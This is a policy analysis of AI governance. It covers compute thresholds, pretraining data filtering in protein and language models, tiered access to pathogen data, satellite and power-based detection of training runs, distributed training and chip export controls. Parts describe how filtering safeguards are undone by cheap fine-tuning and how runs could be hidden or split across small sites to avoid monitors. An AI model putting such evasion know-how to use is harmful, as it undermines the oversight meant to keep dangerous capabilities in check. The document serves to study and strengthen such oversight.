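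The protein language models studied in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) are small. The largest had three billion parameters and trained on about 315 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which two H100s could do in under three months. Compute governance offers almost no protection against a run of that size.

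The 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, tried to cover such models with its lower threshold of 10^23 operations. The order used the type of training data to decide which threshold applied, but it did not restrict the data itself. Even the lower threshold was about 18 times the compute used to train Maiwald and colleagues' largest model.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting the data instead. It builds on a call from more than 100 researchers who met on the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up early safety rules for genetic engineering. The paper argues that computing power and code are now widely available, while good biological data is costly and takes expertise to produce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), which summarises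 a report from the US National Academies, supports the point about cost, noting that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access at each step:

| Level | Typical data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or people | Managed, with records of use |
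| 2 | How animal viruses move between species or survive outside a host | Users must prove their identity |
| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease or evade immunity | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Which variants of potential pandemic viruses are worse than the natural ones | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment", where they send their code to the data and only checked results may leave. Researchers already use some English health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the environment would also stop scientists from taking away the parameters of a model trained on it. Because people can use the data without getting a copy, access to it can be restricted somewhat like access to a chip. These environments would be expensive because each needs enough secure computing power to train AI models, and Bloomfield and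 colleagues want Congress to help pay.

Their rules would cover only new data, so sequences already in public databases would stay there. An independent board would write the definitions, decide quickly and allow appeals. The rules would bind companies as well as scientists with government grants. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, because open data crosses borders easily.

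Several related proposals are also narrow. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), in *Science*, would restrict only a small set of pathogen data and have governments review the restrictions regularly. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist, wants tiered access to the very large datasets that scientists will create in the coming years, but considers it an open question whether controls on human pathogens alone would be enough. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), applies tiers to the finished tools, with checks on who users are and why they want access. Controls on tools could cover models already trained on public data, provided nobody has published the parameters.

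Restrictions could slow medical research when speed matters most. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, raises this concern about the data levels, though it praises the scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that causes a serious outbreak. That would protect the emergency response, but the data would then be public permanently.

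A model may not need the restricted data at all. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that measurements of what a virus does are especially important, because its genome alone is a poor guide to how it spreads or causes disease. But they note that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will reproduce, and say that the scheme would need revision if models can generalise well from a few types of data. The best evidence on this comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately left data out.

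### Removing dangerous material before training

Developers can remove dangerous material from a training set even when that material is public. The aim is to release a model that people can download but that won't help them with, say, biological weapons. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

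Their filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched each document for technical terms from a list about dangerous biology and kept any document with fewer than two of them. More than 90 percent of documents passed this check. A small language model then read the rest and judged which ones to remove, using less than 1 percent as much compute as training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more of the listed terms, which was 8.4 percent of the main training set.

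O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. They first had to fix the test, because a model could score 46 percent by always choosing the longest answer. In a version where the model rated each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on unrelated subjects.

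The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, added after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps. But the whole attack used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing.

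O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They think finding good text to train on may be harder. The dataset and test they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous dataset might require rarer expertise. If so, filtering is most useful when access to the removed data is also controlled, and does little where that data is already public.

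Filtering also failed when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another AI model, and the filtered models did well when given a scientific abstract containing each answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. The researchers note that someone who can find the right passage could also read it, so the model may add little. A future model could add more if it can combine hundreds of papers that a novice could not understand.

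Maiwald and colleagues tested the same method on specialised protein models. They trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged. The loss was greater in larger models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the score for predicting the effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

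A small part of the data accounted for much of this effect. For the 650-million-parameter model, removing every viral protein and its close relatives took out 4.8 percent of the entries. Removing only the proteins of human-infecting viruses, 0.11 percent of the entries, did almost two-thirds as much damage to viral predictions. A regulator who knew only the size of the training set could not detect such a difference.

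Putting the ability back cost $47 to $79 in the most expensive case. The three-billion-parameter model needed between 1.4 × 10^19 and 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP of fine-tuning, less than half a percent of the compute used to train it. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but Maiwald and colleagues tested nothing above three billion parameters. The dollar figures leave out the work of finding the sequences, most of which are public.

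One result favours Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, the models mostly lost ability on those families and did not compensate by learning from others. Withholding new data on a particular family might therefore work. But the separation was incomplete. Fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone raised its average score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of its original gap with the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so the filtered one remained behind.

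### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The experiments on biology used small models. Moonshot applied a similar method to Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. According to Moonshot's Kimi website, the model is a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. As Moonshot added reinforcement learning, it noticed the model getting steadily better at attacking software.

According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot then traced the ability to text about security in the general data it used between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed both and kept ordinary programming. To measure the effect, it gave the model the source code of programs such as the Linux kernel, with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model had three attempts to make each program run code of the attacker's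 choice.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But without it, the new training would have raised the score 57.2 points above Kimi K3's. The released model still scored 47.7 points above Kimi K3, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the gain.

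A likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best against precise knowledge that appears in only a few documents. Attacking software requires some knowledge of that kind, but it also requires the ability to read code, test ideas and correct mistakes, and a developer cannot remove that ability without ruining the product. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3 after its pretraining had finished, so its result does not show what filtering from the start of pretraining would do.

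*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing parameters that would advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that modest standard, an 81 percent score is acceptable as long as closed models score higher. But one company's voluntary filter does little to limit attackers if they can download a higher-scoring model from a rival.

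### What outsiders can learn about training data

Disclosure rules might still help governments see what developers are doing, even if they cannot stop developers from getting data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models already on the European market by then have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers report the main public datasets, the types of licensed and synthetic data, and the web domains that supplied the most text. California law has required summaries of training datasets since January 2026.

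Lawmakers designed the European summaries largely to help copyright holders check whether developers had used their work, and the template is of limited use for spotting dangerous training runs. Developers report the amount of text in three broad bands: under one billion tokens, one billion to ten trillion (a ten-thousandfold range), and more than ten trillion. The summary's list of large domains would probably miss a small file of pathogen data. The summary also appears only when the model goes on the market, after training has finished, and a developer that keeps its model private does not have to publish one.

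Without such rules, outsiders often learn little about the training data of even open models. Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters and code and described how it collected the training data, but did not release the data itself, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. Outsiders can therefore examine what the model does but can't check the full list of what it learned from.

A sudden rise in visits from a company's web crawlers, programs that copy web pages, might be an earlier sign that it is gathering text for a new model. Many of the crawlers run by large developers identify themselves by name to the sites they visit. But crawlers also collect pages for search engines and for chatbots answering questions, and an operator who wants to hide can omit the name or spread the visits over many addresses. A developer that starts from FineWeb, a public dataset of web text, does not need to crawl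 the web.

Purchases are harder to hide from an auditor. Developers often pay specialists for the tasks and scoring software used in reinforcement learning. A large order for exercises in virology or network attacks would be better evidence of a developer's intentions than the size of its web archive. Auditors could find the order in the same invoices that Casper and colleagues want them to check for spending on compute. They would miss exercises written by the developer's own staff or models. A developer may also produce a dangerous ability without deliberately buying exercises that teach it, as with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

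### How better learning weakens data controls

Any data control has to keep a learner below the amount it needs. Suppose that *W* tokens of useful text on some dangerous skill exist, and that a model needs *d* of them to learn it. The control works only if it withholds more than this share of the text:

1 − *d*/*W*

O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack used about 150 million distinct tokens, since it made two passes through the text. If those tokens were all the useful text in the world, a control would have to withhold more than half of them to stop a model that needed half. It would have to withhold more than 90 percent if the model needed a tenth, and more than 99 percent if it needed a hundredth. As models become more sample-efficient, a smaller leak is therefore enough to defeat the control.

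The formula treats all tokens as interchangeable, which makes it too pessimistic about controlling some kinds of data. If a skill depends on the result of one experiment, even a perfect learner may be unable to guess that result. Controls on new laboratory measurements could therefore outlast controls on textbooks and papers, where the same facts appear many times in different words. The controls on measurements would still fail once a model could predict the result from related data, or once someone repeated the experiment.

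Larger models are more sample-efficient, but so far this has not made filtering easier to undo. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering weakened larger language models more than smaller ones, and Maiwald and colleagues later found the same for protein models. The larger protein models learned faster from each step of fine-tuning, but they needed more data to catch up with their unfiltered counterparts because they had fallen further behind. All these models had a familiar design and fewer than four billion parameters. A new learning method that needed far fewer examples could make filtering easier to undo. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could already use a fact after seeing it once in the prompt.

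Methods that learn from less data currently use much more compute, as the Slowrun contest showed, but for specialised models the extra compute would do little to make training easier to detect by monitoring chips. If learning from scarcer data multiplied the compute for the most compute-intensive recovery in the protein study by a thousand, the total would be 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which seven H100s could do in 100 days.

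## Whether a large training run can be hidden or spread out

Watching for data centres would not reveal a training run on seven H100s. Supporters of compute governance claim only that frontier-sized runs are too big to hide. That claim is easier to test if we separate three questions about a building: whether it contains a large number of AI chips, whether those chips are training a model or serving users, and what model they are training. Outsiders can often find large groups of chips from public sources, but they seldom learn what the chips are doing.

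| Source | Is there a site? | Is it training? | What is it training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Usually, if it is large | No | No |
| Electricity records | They narrow the search | A hint | No |
| Chip sales records | They show owners, not locations | No | No |
| Payments and hiring | They can point to a project | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if one comes forward | Yes | Yes |
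| Power meter on the site | Already known | Probably | No |

### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers built a public database of large AI data centres. They find leads in news reports and company announcements, then search permits and satellite images. They look for cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. The cooling equipment also indicates the size of the operation, because the electricity that chips use turns into heat. From the number and size of the fans, the researchers estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, then how much power the chips draw, and then how many chips there are.

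Estimates of a site's power capacity are fairly good. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, an estimate based on seven cooling towers came to 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit showed. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time.

Images can also show whether a building is in use. In August 2026 Epoch AI concluded that a Huawei building in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, was operating, partly because moving fans had left coloured streaks in a satellite picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Thermal images can also show activity at night. SatVu, which sells them, told DataCentreNews UK that it can distinguish details 3.5 metres across.

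Epoch AI's database of AI data centers has quickly come to cover more of the world's AI computing power. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* listed 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the total. By September 2026 the database had 86 sites with 44 percent, according to *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent.

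Epoch AI has concentrated on the largest sites, most of them American, so the missing half is not evidence of concealment. But some of the gaps would matter to an inspector. Many sites below 100 megawatts are too obscure to appear in the news, and Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), shows how much outsiders depend on what owners choose to publish. Its data on 500 systems came mainly from company announcements and existing lists. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the data and China 15 percent. The largest system, xAI's original Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the data cover only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, including 43 percent of Meta's chips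 and none of Apple's. Companies gain little by publicising their smaller systems, and Chinese owners may want to avoid the attention of American regulators. In 2022, China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, after American sanctions had followed several earlier announcements.

### How small a site observers can find

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, is the most systematic estimate of what observers would miss. It concludes that outsiders can still find most sites with 10,000 H100s if the owner doesn't try to hide them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. The estimate assumes about one kilowatt of power per chip. The amount of training in the table follows from the H100 speed assumed earlier.

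| Chips | Power | Training in 100 days | Cooling visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP | Ordinary air conditioning |

Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a cooling tower on such a small building stands out. Joshua Clymer tested a program for finding data centres in satellite images. The program detected every site above ten megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones.

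These findings suggest a much thinner safety margin than the earlier calculations, which assumed that watchers could detect any run of 10^24 FLOP. If they can reliably find only sites with 10,000 H100s, a 100-day run could reach 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP undetected. For an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP, the margin is then less than threefold, and at tenfold annual progress it would last under six months. Detecting runs of 10^24 FLOP therefore requires registered chips or inspections as well as satellites.

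Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. These are judgements, not measured probabilities of discovery. The ten-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records are of limited help in finding a hidden training run, because many other facilities also draw a lot of power. A utility would notice a ten-megawatt load that runs day and night, but the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres of at least that size, as well as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, some of which can draw 500 megawatts.

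Investigators can also use sales records to trace the chips instead of looking for the buildings. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would still leave enough chips for a very large secret cluster. A million chips as fast as an H100 could complete 10^26 FLOP in three days, though nobody has suggested that one owner holds them all.

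Governments can also look for the people and money behind a project. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests searching financial data for chip rentals and unusual hiring, interviewing researchers and the people close to them, and giving insiders an anonymous way to report secret work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a data centre needs many specialised components besides its chips, so governments can also look for leads among suppliers. These methods depend less on the size of the building, and an insider may know exactly what the project is for. But a small project has fewer employees and suppliers who might talk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers gathering intelligence from human sources highly feasible within a year, whereas many proposed chip mechanisms still need years of research.

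### Telling training from other work

Training leaves traces in a site's power use. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes it as a fairly steady load, with thousands of chips running near full power for days or months. The load from serving users varies more. Hourly electricity records may therefore suggest that a site is training a model, but Ansari warns that power use alone cannot distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Software has identified training with 95 percent accuracy, but it used data from the network and chips of a cooperative cloud provider.

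Faster power measurements can reveal the repeating steps of an ordinary training run. In each step, all the chips calculate at high power, then draw about 30 percent less while they exchange results. The cycle repeats roughly once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that looks for this rhythm in the power supply of a whole facility. The rhythm drifts when chips overheat or network links slow down, so the detector uses a method adapted from one that sonar operators and astronomers use to follow signals whose frequency drifts.

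In simulations, the detector caught at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. Since a day contains 288 five-minute periods, an innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues combined the results over time, which cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1 percent for a whole day. Even against the most effective of the eight kinds of disguise they tried, the detector caught 87 percent of simulated runs within a day, and small-scale training suggested that this disguise would almost double the compute needed.

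The result is promising for inspectors but of little use to outsiders, because somebody must first find the building and gain access to it, then install a meter the operator can't control. The test data came from a model of a data centre, and nobody has checked the part that simulates serving users against real measurements. The detector also looks for a regular rhythm, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of ordinary model use might produce a similar one. They add that they did not test training without synchronised steps.

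Even a reliable alarm would not show how large the training run was. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, concludes that energy use sets only a weak limit on how much computing a dishonest operator could have done. This matters wherever the law permits small runs but prohibits large ones.

Power use also does not show what a model is learning. Training a model to predict the weather and training one to design malware could produce the same pattern of power use. Outsiders often do not know whose model it is, either. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's capacity at 199,000 H100s, but lists its user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Matching models to the systems that trained them remains difficult even after developers have announced the models. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues looked for the systems behind the 25 largest known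 training runs. They found a plausible match for about half, and official confirmation for only a third.

### Why separate sites have to communicate

So far the chips have all been in one place. Distributed training divides a run among several sites, which could make each site too small to attract attention. This is difficult because the sites are all changing the same model. Usually, each group of chips has a copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups average their corrections to keep the copies identical.

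That takes a lot of communication. The corrections for a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 200 gigabytes. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second can move that in four seconds, and a large cluster has many such links working at once. An internet connection of 100 megabits a second would take almost four and a half hours for every step.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method for training a model across several sites with little communication between them. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. Later versions send the changes in parts while training continues, and other researchers have compressed the changes about 150-fold with little loss of quality. Communicating once every 20 steps with that much compression would reduce the traffic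 3,000-fold.

The largest published run of this kind is Covenant-72B, from 2026. It used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train a model with about 72 billion parameters over the internet, and its chips spent 94.5 percent of their time computing. The model matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. A run of 10^26 FLOP would still need about 200 times as much compute.

Leading companies also train across several sites, but they do so partly because no single place can supply enough electricity. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI have used chips on more than one campus for large models. One Epoch AI study described a hypothetical network of 23 large data centres, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and drawing ten gigawatts in total. Each would draw more than 400 megawatts, so it would be easy to find by satellite. A regulator who counted each campus separately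 could still underestimate the size of the run.

### What Rahman's model predicts

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of MIRI models how large a training run someone could carry out using only small sites. The model assumes that no site has more computing power than 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would leave unregistered. It also assumes that the sites have 100-megabit connections and that the run may last about two years.

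Rahman starts with the operations that all the chips perform and multiplies them by an efficiency factor:

useful compute = total compute × η

η = η_sync × η_compression × η_copies

Communicating less often wastes about 2 to 10 percent of the compute, and compression wastes about 1 percent. The main loss comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different text and diverged. This leaves between 15 and 90 percent of the compute useful, depending on the number of copies and the size of the model. Some arrangements also divide one copy among several sites, which adds another loss.

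Rahman then makes a separate deduction for limited memory. A small site cannot hold a very large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on more text than is efficient. The last column of the table shows how much compute a well-planned run in one data centre would need to produce an equally good model.

| Useful compute | Cost of hardware | Number of sites | Equivalent well-planned run |
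|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 34 | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Spreading a training run across small sites is cheap at 10^25 FLOP but extremely wasteful at 10^26. The larger run costs more than 120 times as much, but the resulting model is only as good as one given about three times as much training. A company or government with $3.8 billion for chips would do far better with one large data centre, if it were allowed to build one. The high cost is only a temporary barrier. If better methods cut the compute needed for an ability from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, the hardware for training it across small sites would cost $31 million instead of $3.8 billion.

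The figures for the largest runs are uncertain. Rahman calibrated the efficiency losses on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough fresh text, which at 10^26 FLOP could mean tens of trillions of tokens. At present rates of improvement, Rahman calculates that a developer should not train for longer than about four and a half months, so a two-year run makes sense only if an agreement has slowed progress elsewhere. A shorter run would need more sites or produce a weaker model, though Rahman thinks it could still pass the thresholds. However, distributed methods are improving, and Covenant-72B did better than Rahman had originally assumed.

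For now, distributed training is mainly a problem for strict agreements. The 34 sites in the table would have 544 chips in total, far fewer than the 10,000 that satellites can reliably detect in one building. Unless a rule required owners to register small clusters, a developer would have little reason to split those chips across sites.

### Making small sites easier to find

Rahman recommends closing part of the gap by registering clusters according to memory as well as speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay below a limit on computing power and still hold a large model. The proposed rule would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that a secret developer would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and that a run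 of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 percent more. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), published a month earlier, estimated that the cost would nearly double. MIRI has added the rule to its draft agreement.

Chip tracking addresses the problem more directly, because an inefficient network needs more chips in total. If a registry covers most of the world's chips, a developer will struggle to collect thousands without anyone noticing. Chips that report their location would also help, but many already in use cannot. Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against governments.

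Forensic accounting, which follows payments and purchases, works best on expensive projects. Rahman estimates that the hardware for a distributed run as large as that of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, would cost $441 million. A private company could hardly hide such a purchase from auditors, but one of $1.6 million is much less conspicuous.

Every additional site also needs people to install and repair its equipment, and any of them might report it. Rahman would reward those who do as the US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards people who expose financial fraud, with 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill that would apply this approach to illegal chip exports. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to be highly effective against private groups but not against governments, whose employees a foreign reward scheme may not reach. After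 a report, inspectors arriving at short notice could use evidence from one site to build a case against the whole network. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed because they would burden everyone, and doubts that monitoring internet traffic would work.

MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could hide a distributed run from all these measures together. That confidence seems reasonable for a network of thousands of sites. It is harder to justify at 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, because a run of that size needs only two sites in Rahman's model. Two sites require few technicians and a modest budget, and the memory rule makes little difference to an AI model that small. At that scale, enforcement would depend almost entirely on knowing where the chips are.

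## The view that seeing a training run does not mean being able to stop it

A government that knew where every large cluster was and what it was computing could still be unable to stop someone from training a dangerous model. To stop a run, a government also needs legal authority over the developer, a supply it can cut off, an agreement that the developer's own government will honour, or a credible threat.

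This objection applies even to determined governments, because a government has full authority only inside its own borders, and a model trained in one country can do harm in any other. The states best able to resist outside pressure are also likely to have their own chips and engineers. If so, the size of a frontier run ensures that other countries will hear about it but does little to help them stop it.

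Governments also have very little time to stop a run. Sanctions and negotiations usually take years, but a frontier run usually lasts a few months, and Colossus 2 could in principle complete 10^26 FLOP in two days.

### Who is training the model

How much a government can do depends mostly on who is doing the training.

| Developer | Means of stopping the run | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A company at home | Courts, police, the electricity supply | No law may allow it, and the company can lobby against one |
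| A company abroad | Its own government, or its supply of chips | The host government may want the model |
| An allied state | Chip exports and diplomatic pressure | The ally may control part of the chip supply chain |
| A rival state | Export controls, a treaty, sabotage | The rival can make chips and retaliate |
| The government's own secret programme | Whistleblowers, courts, the legislature | The officials who could stop it are running it |

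A domestic company is the easiest to stop, since officers can enter the building and a utility can disconnect it. But they need legal authority to do so, and current statutes mostly require reports and tests. Barnett expects resistance to grow as investors fund data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving and as voters come to depend on it. A government with the legal power to stop a run might then be politically unable to use it.

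Allies can put pressure on each other. The United States can withhold Nvidia's chips from the Netherlands, but the Dutch government decides whether ASML may export its lithography machines. American controls on China would be much weaker without Dutch help.

Secret state programmes are the hardest case. Barnett points out that states may have large numbers of AI chips in military data centres that they would refuse to open, and that a government expecting a worldwide ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand. Even a state with no secret programme has to convince rivals of that when they cannot see inside its bases.

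### The reactor at Yongbyon

North Korea's nuclear programme is the obvious precedent for a visible danger. In the early 1980s, American satellites photographed a small reactor being built at Yongbyon. It started up in 1986 and could make enough plutonium for roughly one bomb a year. International inspectors arrived in 1992 and soon found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

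In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the site, but it feared a war in which North Korean artillery would devastate Seoul, so it negotiated instead. North Korea froze the reactor in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors of a different type, and inspectors stayed at Yongbyon for eight years. When the deal collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

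The North Korean case supports the objection, since observers followed the plutonium programme for two decades and the country still built a nuclear weapon. It also shows that observation can help when combined with an agreement. The reactor stayed off for as long as inspectors were there to confirm it and both governments thought the agreement worth keeping.

Detection also failed. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall at Yongbyon containing about 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. Outsiders had not identified the hall, although Yongbyon was one of the most closely watched sites in the world. Enriching uranium for a bomb requires no reactor and gives off little heat. Similarly, a more efficient learning method would make it possible to train a dangerous model without a giant data centre.

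In other respects AI is easier to control than plutonium was. Yongbyon's reactor burned natural uranium, which North Korea mined itself, and followed a public British design from the 1950s, so no foreign supplier could shut it down by refusing to sell. But a frontier cluster needs tens of thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers. The incentives may also differ. North Korea's leaders wanted a bomb for protection, whereas a government that believed it might lose control of a model would have its own reasons to stop.

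The nuclear comparison is too optimistic in two ways. First, a developer can copy a finished model in hours, which is impossible with plutonium, so intervening late is worse. Second, the United States and China are the states that would have to accept restraint, and the sanctions that isolated a poor country of about 20 million people would be very hard to impose on either.

### Cutting off the chips

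Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These controls are the only leverage over a rival that any government now uses on a large scale, and they have had three gaps.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If one owner had that many H100s, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. But the smuggled chips went to many buyers, so the figure matters more for the total available to Chinese developers than for any single run.

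China also makes its own chips. Its manufacturers cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, but they can produce slower chips with older equipment. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He also warned against taking too much comfort from that figure, because China was catching up quickly. Even at half the speed of an H100, 200,000 chips would finish 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Export controls can therefore limit the number and size of China's large runs, but it is too late for them to prevent such runs altogether.

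The remaining way around limits on physical chip shipments was to rent chips in third countries. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions one reported arrangement, in which Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says its rule of 19 November is meant to stop companies from avoiding the limits this way.

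Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Sites that operate as a unified whole count as one data centre. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers.

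The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its maximum speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. MIRI puts 16 H100s at 253,440 units, so the American threshold is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips could perform 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, more than twice what Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow anyone. The same chips could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, in about five months. Runs that were near the frontier two years ago could therefore stay under the threshold, and a company could try to rent just under the limit from each of several data centres that appear unconnected.

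Enforcement depends on future chip sales. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". American officials cannot shut down a machine in Johor, but they can threaten to deny its owner the next generation of chips. That threat is serious for a business that must keep buying chips, but weak if the owner already has enough for the run in question.

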